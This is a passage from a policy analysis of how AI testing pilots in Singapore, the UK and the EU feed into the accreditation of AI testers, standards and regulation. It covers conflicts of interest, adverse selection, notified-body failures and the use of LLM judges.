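Singapore's sponsors could reply that product failures are beside the point, because the pilot existed to improve testing. One useful result is IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which draws on a public consultation and the experience of the more than 30 companies in the pilot. Publishing scores too early can also mislead. When government AI safety institutes from several countries tested models together, they reported lessons about procedure "rather than the output of the testing itself", according to NIST. Their first lesson was that small differences in method, such as the version of a benchmark, can have a large effect on the result. If the method is unsettled, a single published error rate might reflect the tester's choices more than the quality of the product.

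This is a good argument against league tables and pass marks, but a less convincing one for withholding every figure, because a claim about a method usually rests on results. Advai concluded that standard test sets were a poor guide to how well CheckMate's system would withstand attack. The obvious evidence would be a comparison of the failure rates on the 450 ready-made prompts and the 386 that Advai's experts wrote. Without those two rates, other testers have to trust the conclusion of a firm that sells expert-led attacks.

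The hospital's most valuable lesson about method, that correct advice can rest on a wrong fact, came from a product failure. Softserve could not have explained the lesson without admitting that the tool got facts wrong, and the admission doesn't seem to have harmed the hospital.

Some results about methods are missing too. The agreed scope at Changi General Hospital included a comparison between Softserve's new approach and the hospital's existing automated score, which came from a popular open-source tool. The AI Verify Foundation reports that detailed checks on each fact would help improve the system, but it doesn't report how often the old score was wrong. Other hospitals may be using the same tool to score their own summaries, and its error rate is the finding that could have helped them most.

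## How pilots lead to the accreditation of testers

A hospital hiring an AI tester would like to know how well the tester did its earlier jobs. In Singapore it can't easily find out, because the results of those jobs stay between the tester and its clients. Accreditation partly makes up for this by giving every buyer an accreditor's opinion of the tester without revealing confidential results. How useful that opinion is depends on what the accreditor examines and how hard its assessment is to pass.

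Singapore accredited its first testers 20 months after launching its pilot. About seven months after the pilot's launch, the British government published its view that the market wasn't ready for accreditation.

### Singapore's path from pilot to programme

When the AI Verify Foundation launched the pilot, one outcome it wanted was a basis for "potential accreditation programmes in the future". By the end, some participants wanted accreditation too, and the Foundation's *What's next?* lists it as one of four themes they raised for future work. The only supporter it quotes is Miguel Fernandes of the testing firm Resaro, who thought accreditation could help ensure "a common standard of assessment". It's unclear how many of the 33 organisations agreed with him, or whether any deployers did.

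Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026. According to EDB (2026), Singapore's economic development agency, the AI Verify Foundation's reason for the programme was that nobody had clearly defined a qualified AI testing firm, which made it hard for businesses to identify capable ones. The programme launched on 14 October. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, lists the first five accredited firms as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The foundation had not announced a second batch on its news page by the start of December.

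AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the public page for applicants, set out five criteria in August 2026:

- technical competence, which the foundation checks by comparing the services a firm claims to offer with guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit
- good standing, which means a relevant track record and "a commitment of business activity in Singapore"
- financial sustainability
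- operational readiness and capacity
- a match between the firm's declared business and what it can actually do

Applying is free, and a firm must apply for renewal after 12 months. The foundation offers accredited firms introductions to potential customers and a chance to contribute to standards. The programme is open only to firms that sell testing as a service, although the pilot's participants had asked for a scheme that would cover testing software too.

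Accreditation applies to a documented set of risks, and the foundation warns buyers that it leaves out new risks, differences between deployments and problems from connecting an application to other companies' systems. A test by an accredited firm also doesn't cover later changes to the application. These limits are reasonable for any test, but they exclude a lot of what can go wrong with an AI application whose underlying model changes every few months.

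### The missing impartiality test

None of the five criteria concerns impartiality or conflicts of interest, and the foundation's launch notice mentions neither. The notice says the first five firms showed technical competence and met the requirements for operational readiness, financial sustainability and good standing. The foundation does not appear to have published fuller rules. It may ask applicants about conflicts privately, but buyers can't rely on a check that hasn't been announced.

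This is unusual for accreditation. The ISO standards for laboratories and certifiers both require impartiality, and the UK government describes accreditation as confirming that an organisation can do its work "competently, impartially, and consistently". Singapore's national accreditation body, the Singapore Accreditation Council, is more conventional. Its *Terms and Conditions for Accreditation* (2026) has sections on conflicts of interest, complaints, suspension and appeals. The AI Verify Foundation is a separate body, and its page for applicants covers none of these.

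Impartiality could arguably be left out of accreditation, because a conflict of interest usually arises between a tester and a particular client, and examining the tester alone can't rule one out. PwC might be free of conflicts when it tests one bank's chatbot and have a serious one at the next bank, where it also sells consulting. The market is also young, so a ban on testing for consultancy clients could exclude several of the most experienced firms. Instead of a ban, the foundation could require each firm to look for conflicts before every job and tell the client what it found, much as the laboratory standard does.

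Financial sustainability affects independence indirectly, because a firm that is short of money depends more on each client and has more to lose by giving one of them bad news. But the criterion may count against small firms and non-profits, which are sometimes the testers with the fewest commercial ties. The commitment to business in Singapore serves the country's industrial aims and has no obvious connection to the quality of a test.

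Under the published criteria, accreditation is evidence of a tester's competence but not of its independence. This gap matters mainly because buyers may not notice it. AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026), an account of the week in which the minister announced the programme, presents the programme as supporting "credible, independent testing". It also quotes Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion, who said that with accreditation "we can prove that we are competent, there is independence".

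The foundation introduces testers to deployers, accredits testers, and is a subsidiary of the agency that wrote the guidelines it uses to assess them. Because it charges no fee, it loses no income by rejecting an applicant, which removes one of the most common sources of bias in certification. But it wants a testing market to exist, and rejecting most applicants would leave deployers with few firms to hire. Technology companies also have a say in its direction through its premier members, and several of these companies sell the models on which deployers build their applications.

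### The UK begins with a profession

In its September 2025 roadmap, DSIT compared three measures it could support to improve the quality of AI assurance. The first was *professionalisation*, in which individuals who show the right skills gain a certificate or a place on a register. The second was *process certification*, a quality mark for a particular method, such as a way of auditing for bias. The third was the *accreditation* of whole firms. Certification of AI products was out of scope.

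DSIT agreed that quality was a problem. It reported that some certificates in AI assurance existed, but that their quality was hard to judge and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

It still judged accreditation premature because assurance firms offer such varied services that it would be difficult to write one set of requirements for all of them, and because there are few technical standards for an accreditor to apply. Singapore avoids the first problem by accrediting firms for specific testing skills, and addresses the second by using IMDA's guidelines in place of an international standard. The second solution is weaker because the guidelines are voluntary and Singapore's own, so accreditation against them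 may not mean much to a buyer in London.

DSIT worried that process certification would be slow and expensive, especially for small firms. It gave the example of the Common Criteria for security products, where certification takes six months to a year on average and the cost has deterred many firms. It also worried that certifying a method would imply that experts agree on it when they don't, and would make it harder for firms to improve their methods. These last two worries seem well founded. Most of the testers in Singapore's pilot used an LLM to score answers, and the Airlock's Philips project showed how often an LLM judge can disagree with experts, so certifying that method in 2025 would have been hard to justify.

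DSIT therefore chose professionalisation, though it thought even a regulated professional body would be premature. DSIT's model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets a standard of competence for people working in cyber security. DSIT promised a consortium to do the preparatory work.

The consortium launched nine months later, in June 2026. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), BCS, the chartered institute for IT, chairs the consortium, and techUK, a trade association for technology companies, leads its industry advisory group. The National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute lead on measurement and innovation. In its first year, which runs to mid-2027, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills needed for different assurance jobs, and map the information that testers need from their clients. A professional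 certificate would come later, probably for auditors first.

A code for individuals could supply some of what Singapore's criteria lack. An auditor who can lose a professional registration has a personal reason to resist an employer who wants to please a client. No such registration exists yet, and until one does, the code will depend on goodwill. The code would also do little about a firm's owners or the other services the firm sells. Accountants address this with rules for firms as well as for their staff.

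The consortium's leaders have interests of their own. The roadmap records that BCS had called for registration of AI assurance professionals, and BCS says that its recommendations "feature throughout the Roadmap". BCS already awards qualifications and keeps professional registers, so it is a natural candidate to run the scheme it recommended. techUK describes its task as representing the companies "building, buying and deploying AI", so the future clients of AI auditors will help to write the auditors' code of ethics. They know the work, and a code that no company would accept is of little use. But the most important question for the code is what an auditor should do when a client wants a bad finding kept quiet, and clients have a stake in the answer. BCS said in 2025 that the consortium would also bring in civil society, but techUK's account of the launch names no civil society group.

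Accreditation has advanced in one part of the British market, the certification of AI management systems. In November 2025, BSI, the national standards body, announced that UKAS had accredited it to certify these systems against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (BSI, 2025). The roadmap had described this accreditation as a pilot only two months earlier. The certificates cover how an organisation manages its AI, so a company could hold one even if its chatbot gave bad advice.

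### CREST's private accreditation

The security testing industry has not waited for either government to set up accreditation. CREST, a non-profit founded in 2006, accredits firms that do penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. In August 2026 it launched a standard and an accreditation for firms that test the security of AI systems, as Tarre (2026) reports in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*.

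CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, the competence of its staff, its methods, tools and quality controls, and the evidence behind its conclusions. A firm must already hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing or apply for it at the same time. Tests must cover the whole application, including its instructions, data sources and connections to other software, as Singapore's pilot also required. But the scope is narrower than the pilot's because security testers look for what an attacker could do, so they might find no fault in a hospital tool that miscounts polyps.

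This accreditation is separate from one that CREST opened a month earlier for firms that use AI in their own penetration testing. Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, reported that more than 50 members had already started on the earlier one. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten firms to gain it. It shows that these firms govern their own use of AI, but not that they can test other organisations' AI.

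| | Singapore | UK consortium | CREST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains recognition | Firms that test AI applications | Individuals, under a later scheme | Firms that test the security of AI systems |
| Who runs it | AI Verify Foundation | BCS as chair, with DSIT's support | CREST and its members |
| What it covers | Technical skill, track record, finances and capacity | A code of ethics and a skills framework, both in preparation | Staff, methods, tools, quality controls and evidence |
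| Position in autumn 2026 | Five firms accredited | First-year work under way | Launched in August |

CREST's members are the firms it accredits, and they helped write the new standard through its AI working group. The danger is that members will set a standard they can all meet. But they also have a reason to make it demanding, because accreditation that every firm can get won't help any of them win business. Which motive is stronger probably depends on whether buyers want to find their weaknesses before a criminal does or only need a report to satisfy an insurer.

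### When weak firms want the badge most

Accreditation is worth more to a testing firm that customers have no other reason to trust. Suppose applying costs a firm £5,000 in staff time. A respected firm would gain only £2,000 of extra business, because its clients already trust it, so it doesn't apply. A firm that does poor work would gain £20,000, so it applies if it has more than a one-in-four chance of passing. Unless the examination is strict, most accredited firms will be ones that do poor work, a problem economists call adverse selection.

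TRUSTe, an American company that sold privacy seals to websites, is the best-known example. Sites with the seal promised to follow certain rules on personal data, and TRUSTe relied heavily on their own accounts of what they did. The economist Benjamin Edelman tested what the seal was worth in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, a study he first circulated in 2006. He looked up about half a million popular websites in SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically visited sites, gave them e-mail addresses to see whether spam followed, and checked their downloads for spyware.

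SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal as untrustworthy, more than twice the 2.5% rate among sites without it. Sites with a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

One objection is that the seal concerned privacy, while SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware, so a site could keep its promises to TRUSTe and still get a bad rating. This has some merit, but most visitors would have taken a seal about trust to mean that a site wouldn't infect their computer. Another objection is that commercial sites are more likely both to want a seal and to send unwanted e-mail, but the difference remained when Edelman compared only sites with complex commercial features.

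In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out more than 1,000 promised annual reviews of companies holding its seal between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. Singapore's 12-month term is a sensible protection against accredited firms that get worse, but only if the foundation re-examines each one with some care.

Free applications make adverse selection less likely in one way and more likely in another. If the cost in the example falls from £5,000 to £1,000, the respected firm also finds it worthwhile to apply, which improves the pool. But the poor firm now applies if it has even a one-in-20 chance of passing, so only the examination can keep it out. Singapore's criteria suggest that its examination does exclude some poor firms, since the foundation checks that firms can do what they claim. The first five firms also don't look like TRUSTe's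 customers. PwC hardly needs accreditation to get a meeting with a bank, and all five were among the testers in the pilot. The risk will be greater with later batches if unknown firms begin to see accreditation as the cheapest way to look established.

### When certifiers are lenient and nobody checks them

Certifiers and the public authorities that approve them can both have an incentive to be lenient, as European medical device regulation shows. To sell a higher-risk device in the EU, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a *notified body*. These bodies are usually private companies, and national authorities approve them. Under the rules in force until 2021, a manufacturer could choose any suitable notified body in any member state and paid its fees. A strict notified body therefore risked losing clients to a more lenient one, and a strict national authority risked sending business abroad.

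In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in its approved design. About 300,000 women around the world had received PIP's implants, which proved more likely to rupture than others. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system and design. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand, so the company had time to hide the industrial silicone. In those years it never examined the implants or the business records, which might have shown how little medical silicone PIP was buying.

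TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it and that the law did not require it to do more. The EU's Court of Justice partly agreed in 2017. It ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they saw evidence that a device might not comply. Courts in France and Germany have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland is liable to the women affected.

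PIP is stronger evidence of weak supervision than of competition. Nothing in the case shows that TÜV Rheinland was lenient to keep a client, and a well-organised fraud can fool an honest certifier. Better evidence of competition came in 2012, when reporters from the *British Medical Journal* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an invented hip implant. It had the same dangerous features as implants already withdrawn, yet they found a notified body willing to approve it. The sting shows that a determined manufacturer could find a lenient certifier, but not how many manufacturers were looking for one.

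The EU tightened its supervision of notified bodies from 2013. Before then, each country had examined its own. Under the new joint assessments, experts from the European Commission and two other member states also took part, which made it harder for a national authority to be lenient with a local firm. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from around 80 to fewer than 60 over the next few years, as some lost their status or gave it up. The Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in 2021, made notified bodies apply again under stricter requirements. It also requires them to make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer of higher-risk devices at least once every five years.

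Only about 20 notified bodies had qualified under the tighter rules when the regulation took effect. Manufacturers waited so long for certificates that in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines to 2027 and 2028 to keep existing devices on the market. Some of the certifiers that had not qualified may have been competent. If a government starts with loose rules and tightens them after a scandal, its industry may already depend on the loose rules.

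AI accreditation isn't yet exposed to the same competition, because testers can get Singapore's accreditation only from the AI Verify Foundation. EU law similarly protects ordinary accreditation by giving each country a single national accreditation body and forbidding these bodies to compete. Competition among the testers themselves, though, closely resembles the situation with medical devices. Deployers choose their tester, and the foundation has to detect any that attract clients by being lenient. Its published criteria describe an examination before accreditation and another at renewal, but no surprise checks in between, and test results are confidential. If the foundation never sees the reports that an accredited firm writes for its clients, it will learn that the firm is lenient only if somebody complains.

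None of this does much harm while deployers want tests only for their own use, but that may be changing. techUK reports that investors are asking for evidence of assurance before funding a company, and that insurers are considering it when they decide on cover.

### Whether early participants keep their lead

The names of all five accredited firms are on the pilot's list of testers, although the entry for PwC doesn't specify the national firm. Between them, the five worked on nine of the pilot's 17 applications and nine of the 13 that the Sandbox has added since.

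| Accredited firm | Applications in the pilot | Later applications in the Sandbox | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDX | 3 (one shared with Aiquris) | 3 | 6 |
| Knovel | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Resaro | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Vulcan | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| PwC | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All five | 9 of 17 | 9 of 13 | 18 of 30 |

Most of what looks like a strong advantage for early participants seems to arise before the foundation makes any decision. Eight firms had publicly shown interest by about the time of the announcement. The foundation named AIDX, Asenion, Knovel, PwC, Resaro and Vulcan, and The Edge Singapore adds Advai and Ernst & Young. All but Ernst & Young had been in the pilot, if one counts Asenion as the successor to Fairly AI, the firm for which Lee-Madan spoke in 2025. If the foundation had chosen five of the eight at random, all five would have come from the pilot more than a third of the time. The list is therefore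 no evidence that the foundation favoured firms it knew, though it does suggest that few others were interested or had heard of the scheme early enough.

Three of the eight, Advai, Asenion and Ernst & Young, were not in the first batch. Nobody has said whether they applied, or, if they did, whether the foundation turned them down or is still examining them. The requirement to do business in Singapore may have deterred some firms, since Advai is based in London and at least four of the five accredited firms are based in Singapore. Ten of the 15 testers on the pilot's list have not been accredited so far, so taking part was clearly not enough to gain accreditation. Some of the ten mainly sell software and may not qualify.

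Early participants probably learned things that make them better testers, and a fair examination ought to reward that. Softserve learned from its work at Changi General Hospital that correct advice can rest on a wrong fact, which a firm that had only read about LLM testing might well have missed. But participants also gained advantages that have little to do with skill. They built a track record, which is one of the criteria, through work the foundation already knew about. They could comment on the Starter Kit that the foundation now uses to judge them. In its launch notice, the foundation thanks unnamed "industry partners" for helping to shape the accreditation programme itself. CREST openly makes a similar offer, telling the first applicants that they can help shape how AI assurance develops.

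Customer introductions could help accredited firms keep their lead. These firms meet more deployers, do more tests, and so have a longer track record when they apply for renewal, while a newcomer has to build its record without introductions. The Sandbox already shows some concentration, as only one of the eight testers that worked on its 13 later applications, Dynamo AI, was new to the programme. IMDA asks prospective testers for technical expertise in designing and scaling AI tests, which a firm can demonstrate more easily if it has already done this work in the pilot.

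However, deployers don't appear to be locked in to their first tester. All three organisations that returned to the Sandbox with a second application changed testers. Changi General Hospital moved from Softserve to Guardrails AI, Fourtitude from AIDX to Dynamo AI, and NCS from Parasoft to Aiquris. They may have needed different skills for the second application, or the foundation may have introduced someone new. Testing a deployer's first application did not guarantee a firm the second, even for AIDX, which has tested more applications in the programme than any other firm.

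It is too early to say whether accreditation will change this, because the first accredited firms have held their status for less than two months. AsiaOne reports that IMDA's chief executive has encouraged more experienced testing firms to apply, and the lack of a fee should help them. The foundation could make this much easier to judge by publishing how many firms apply, how many it rejects, and how many of the applicants and rejected firms had taken part in the pilot or the Sandbox. The first renewals, due in October 2027, will also show whether it is willing to withdraw accreditation from a firm it has worked with for years.

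## How pilots feed into standards and regulation

The AI Verify Foundation judges testing firms partly against IMDA's Starter Kit, which some of those firms helped shape by taking part in the pilot. The MHRA has used its Airlock projects to develop recommendations for British regulation. In the EU, companies will be able to get a report on their own tests from a national sandbox and submit it to the bodies that check whether their products are legal.

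### Singapore's Starter Kit

IMDA released a draft of the kit for a four-week consultation at about the time the pilot ended. The consultation closed on 25 June 2025, and version 1.0 followed in January 2026. The draft covered four risks, and version 1.0 covers five: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decision making, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. In its introduction to the kit, IMDA credits the pilot, industry workshops, experts from Singapore's cyber security and government technology agencies, and feedback from more than 60 companies.

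A company that follows the kit picks the risks that apply to its application and sets a threshold for each. It then tests the application's output and, where useful, individual components such as filters, and compares the results with its thresholds. IMDA leaves the thresholds to each organisation, on the grounds that a tool for medical diagnosis has to be more accurate than one that answers general customer questions. When the foundation uses the kit to assess a testing firm, it can therefore check whether the firm knows how to test for data leaks, but the kit doesn't specify an acceptable number of leaks.

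The kit seems to contain a weaker version of one of the pilot's best lessons. Softserve's work at Changi General Hospital showed that correct advice can rest on a wrong fact, and the pilot's report advised testers to "look under the hood". The kit recommends testing components, but "particularly when output results are not up to expectations". A tester who tested components only after seeing a bad output would have missed the wrong facts at the hospital.

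Version 1.0 also lists ten "core benchmarks", which are ready-made tests for common situations. In January 2026 IMDA was still developing five of them. Two of the others come from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and the remaining three from Lakera, Meta and Microsoft. A deployer whose application runs on a Meta model could therefore follow official guidance and test the application's resistance to attack with Meta's own benchmark. This overlap matters less when outsiders can inspect the benchmark. IMDA also warns that the benchmarks it chose may have limitations.

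IMDA has worked even more closely with one testing firm, Resaro. The two worked with Singapore Airlines to test the airline's search assistant, and Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* presents the method as a reference point for future testers. Resaro is now one of the five accredited firms. It is well placed to describe a test it has run, but a rival that prefers another method may have to explain to clients why it doesn't use the one developed with IMDA.

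The kit's link to international standards is looser. IMDA says the kit is aligned with ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, particularly its controls on an AI system's life cycle. It also cites the American NIST framework for AI risk and a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The kit is meant to fit these documents, but that doesn't mean an ISO committee has adopted anything from the pilot. IMDA hopes the kit will be a first step towards "codifying standards for AI testing and assurance".

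### The Airlock's recommendations

The MHRA makes 31 recommendations in its report on the Airlock's second phase. Thirteen are for the MHRA itself, ten for manufacturers, seven for approved bodies (the organisations that certify medical devices in Britain), and one for everyone involved. The report groups the most important recommendations into four themes.

| Recommendation | Participants that explored the question | Related action |
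|---|---|---|
| Give guidance on planned updates to AI devices | NHS England, DeepX Health, Eye2Gene, Panakeia | Draft regulations of May 2026 include a route for planned updates |
| Clarify when software is a medical device and what its intended purpose covers | Tortus, Numan | MHRA guidance on AI note-takers, July 2026 |
| Explain how to measure the performance of diagnostic AI | Panakeia, Octopath | Turning findings into guidance is an aim of phase three |
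| Consider safeguards for health products that are not medical devices | Numan | The National Commission recommends sharing responsibility across the health system |

The MHRA calls the participants' own case studies the "primary evidence base" for its findings. It also drew on workshops and on an expert committee that included the NHS, other regulators, academics and approved bodies. The approved bodies so advised on rules they will apply, and one recommendation is that they write some of the detailed guidance.

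It's hard to credit the Airlock with either of the measures that have followed. On updates, the Airlock's report recommends putting *predetermined change control plans* into law. In these plans, a manufacturer and its certifier agree in advance which changes to a product won't require a full new assessment. The report came out a month after the MHRA's draft regulations, which were published on 8 May 2026 according to *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hill Dickinson. Early findings may have reached the people drafting the law, since the Airlock held a workshop on the subject in February, but regulators in several countries were already working on the idea.

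The draft also disappointed at least one participant, Panakeia, which makes a tool for detecting cancer in tissue images. Panakeia had concluded that these plans were a promising way to manage updates, but the draft route covers only products that approved bodies assess, which excludes its tool.

MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) explains when a note-taker counts as a medical device, a question that Tortus had explored in the Airlock. Under the guidance, a tool isn't a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to check. It becomes one if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses or advertises it as guiding treatment, even if the maker adds a disclaimer. People at the Airlock's workshop had reached a similar view, giving more weight to what a product did than to how its maker described it. The similarity suggests that the workshop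 may have influenced the guidance, but doesn't prove it.

The guidance lets simpler note-takers go without a Class IIa certificate, which requires an outside assessment. A rule requiring the certificate for every note-taker would have helped Tortus most, because it would have been expensive for its rivals. Tortus had declared its own note-taker a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, when it joined the Airlock, but in June 2026 it became the first company in its market to obtain a Class IIa certificate. In Tortus's *How to buy AVT* (2026), its chief executive declares his conflict of interest and then says that he would buy a Class IIa product if he were an NHS buyer.

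The MHRA developed the guidance jointly with NHS England, according to techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026). The guidance appears to exempt tools like one that NHS England itself makes. One of its examples is a product that drafts a discharge summary from a patient's records for a clinician to review, and the MHRA says that such a product isn't a medical device. NHS England took a tool for writing discharge summaries through the Airlock. The guidance covers voice products, so it may not apply to that tool, but the same reasoning seems to. The example may still be sound, and hospitals need clear advice.

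### From one project to a national framework

The Airlock's findings also went to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025 to advise on a new framework. Law (2025) reported that the Commission's members would include experts from Microsoft and Google, in *MHRA establishes commission to advance AI deployment across the NHS*. The Commission gathered far more evidence than the Airlock could. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that current rules are enough to ensure safety and performance, according to the health technology press article *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (HTN, 2026). It also held public deliberations and sought out groups that officials seldom hear from.

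The Airlock's chapter in that evidence has a much narrower base. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Research Engagement Report* (2026) summarises the programme under four headings: artificial data, hallucinations, explainability and monitoring. Each heading matches the topic of one of the four pilot companies' projects, so each general lesson rests largely on a single project.

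Each successive document stated the lesson on monitoring more confidently. Newton's Tree wrote only that its results "may suggest" a susceptibility to over-reliance on AI. MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (October 2025) then stated that monitoring could detect clinicians becoming over-reliant "due to factors like fatigue and time pressure". The Commission's evidence later included a general statement about the importance of professional experience and working conditions for safety. A reader of that final version can't tell how small the project was, although doctors' tiredness probably does matter and other research may support the point.

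The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* lists a legal mechanism for planned updates, staged authorisation of new products, more reporting of how devices perform in use, and fines for manufacturers that break the law. The Commission also thinks that some products that manufacturers now register as Class I may need an outside check. A cross-government response was to follow separately, according to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

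The Commission also recommends making greater use of regulatory sandboxes. The MHRA, which set up the Commission and runs the Airlock, told the Commission that the Airlock "demonstrates the value of sandbox-based testing". The Commission may have been right to agree, but that evidence came from the agency whose programme stood to grow.

### Exit reports in the EU

In Singapore and Britain, a pilot may change the rules for a whole industry, but it doesn't help a participant prove that its own product complies. Article 57 of the EU's AI Act goes further by requiring every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops and tests a system under a plan agreed with a national authority. When the company leaves, the authority writes an *exit report* on what the company did, the results and what both sides learned.

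The company can use the exit report as evidence that its system meets the Act's requirements. Notified bodies, and the market surveillance authorities that police products on sale, must take the report "positively into account" to speed up their assessments "to a reasonable extent". The report is not a certificate, and a notified body can still refuse to issue one. Many providers of high-risk AI are allowed to assess their own systems, so the report will matter to them mainly if an authority investigates later.

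Article 57 also protects participants from fines. Suppose a company tests a recruitment tool in a sandbox and is found to be missing a record that the Act requires. If the company kept to the agreed plan and followed the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority can't fine it for breaking the Act. A job applicant harmed by the tool could still sue, and the authority could still stop the tests if it found a serious risk that the company couldn't reduce.

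The protection makes it safer for a company to reveal a fault, which is the main benefit British financial firms wanted from a safe harbour. The exit report is harder to defend. The authority that writes it has spent months advising the company, so it is partly reporting on its own advice, which accountants would call a self-review threat. The Act also says a company *may* use its exit report, so one with a poor report can presumably leave it out when it applies to a notified body. Notified bodies are therefore likely to see mostly good reports, which they must treat favourably. The public will see a report only if both the company and the authority agree to publish it.

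Nobody can yet say how much weight these reports will carry, because the EU has postponed the deadline for member states to set up national sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a package of amendments in November 2025, and the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's online timeline, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The EU's AI Office may also set up its own sandbox, according to the European Parliament's summary.

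The law also postponed the rules on high-risk AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a law firm's guide, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A sandbox that opens on the last permitted day will give a recruitment company only four months to test before the rules apply. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the whole Act as a space for "perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning" and argues that this makes it less stable. The repeated changes of date are unlikely to reassure companies that the Act is stable.

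### How a testing habit became official guidance

Using LLMs to judge test results began as the testers' own practice and is now part of Singapore's official tools. Testers used an LLM judge for 13 or 14 of the pilot's 17 applications (the pilot's report gives both figures).

In May 2025, the AI Verify Foundation recommended, as one of four recommendations, that testers use LLM judges "with skill and caution" and have people check the scores. The foundation said that relying on human judgement alone "will not scale". Participants also wanted testing standards that would, where sensible, reflect an official position on LLM judges, so some of the firms that used this method were in effect asking the government to rule on it.

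The foundation then added tests based on the draft Starter Kit to Moonshot, its testing platform. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the test for data disclosure requires an LLM judge, and the example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. The user chooses how many prompts to run and receives a grade from A to E. A developer who relies on that grade alone skips the human checks that most of the pilot's testers carried out. Sandbox participants have to justify using another tool for the same job, so the testers' practice of using LLM judges has become the default.

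Firms that sell automated scoring benefit from this default, as do companies that sell the models used as judges. But LLM judges may also be the only affordable way to score so many answers. The best evidence on whether the default is sound would be how often LLM judges disagreed with human experts in the pilot. Most of the testers who used LLM judges compared the two, so they must have some figures on this, but the sponsors didn't ask for them.

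British officials were more sceptical, probably because they had figures from Philips on how often its LLM judge disagreed with radiologists. NHS England's project in the second phase also confirmed that an LLM judge isn't enough by itself. The evidence sent to the National Commission warns of "circularity" when one AI system evaluates another, and calls for independent scrutiny. Singapore's advice on human checks is similar, but its recommendation rests mostly on the word of firms that use the method, while some of the evidence behind the British warning is public.

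### Expertise or self-interest

Defenders of the pilots reply, with good evidence, that standards written without practitioners fail in use. Much academic work on testing relies on ready-made benchmarks, but the pilot's testers rarely used them except to check for unsafe content, because the benchmarks didn't fit the applications. A committee working only from research papers might have required tests that were useless for checking a hospital's summaries. The Airlock found a similar problem in British rules on which changes to a device are significant. The relevant guidance is so old that many manufacturers consult newer EU guidance instead, although the older text still matters in Britain. A regulator might not learn this without talking to manufacturers.

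The argument shows that practitioners should supply evidence, but not that they should have the main say in what the rules require or that a regulator should hear only from those who volunteered for its pilot.

An outsider trying to tell expertise from self-interest would first want to know who asked for each rule. If only firms that sell automated scoring want a standard to accept it, their support is weak evidence that it works. Support from firms that sell expert review would be much stronger evidence, because they would lose business. A total such as "more than 60 companies" doesn't show who asked for what, so readers would need the comments themselves, with the commenters' names.

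Comparing the draft with the final version can also help. Deployers' self-interest does not easily explain the addition of bias testing to the Starter Kit, since it gives them more work and mostly protects other people, such as job applicants. Only five of the pilot's 17 applications had been tested for bias. Firms that sell bias tests gain from the change, so it would be useful to know whether they proposed it. Leaving thresholds to each organisation suits deployers better. IMDA has a sound reason for this, but it could also have set minimum thresholds for narrow groups of similar applications.

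It also matters which groups took part. IMDA's introduction to the kit credits companies and government experts but mentions no group representing patients, customers or job applicants. The Airlock invited patient representatives to its workshops, and the National Commission went much further. In June 2026 techUK said the industry's priorities were "well represented" in the Commission's evidence. The final recommendations still included fines and closer checks on products that companies now register themselves. Some established firms may welcome stricter rules that hold back competitors, but overall, industry seems to have influenced the process without controlling it.

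IMDA may already be collecting some of the most useful evidence, because it asks Sandbox participants to explain why they left out parts of the kit. A firm might skip the section on bias because its tool only summarises manuals, or because it expects the tool to do badly. If IMDA revises the kit in response to these explanations without publishing them, readers won't know which kind of reason led to the change.

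## Ways to make a pilot more independent, and what they cost

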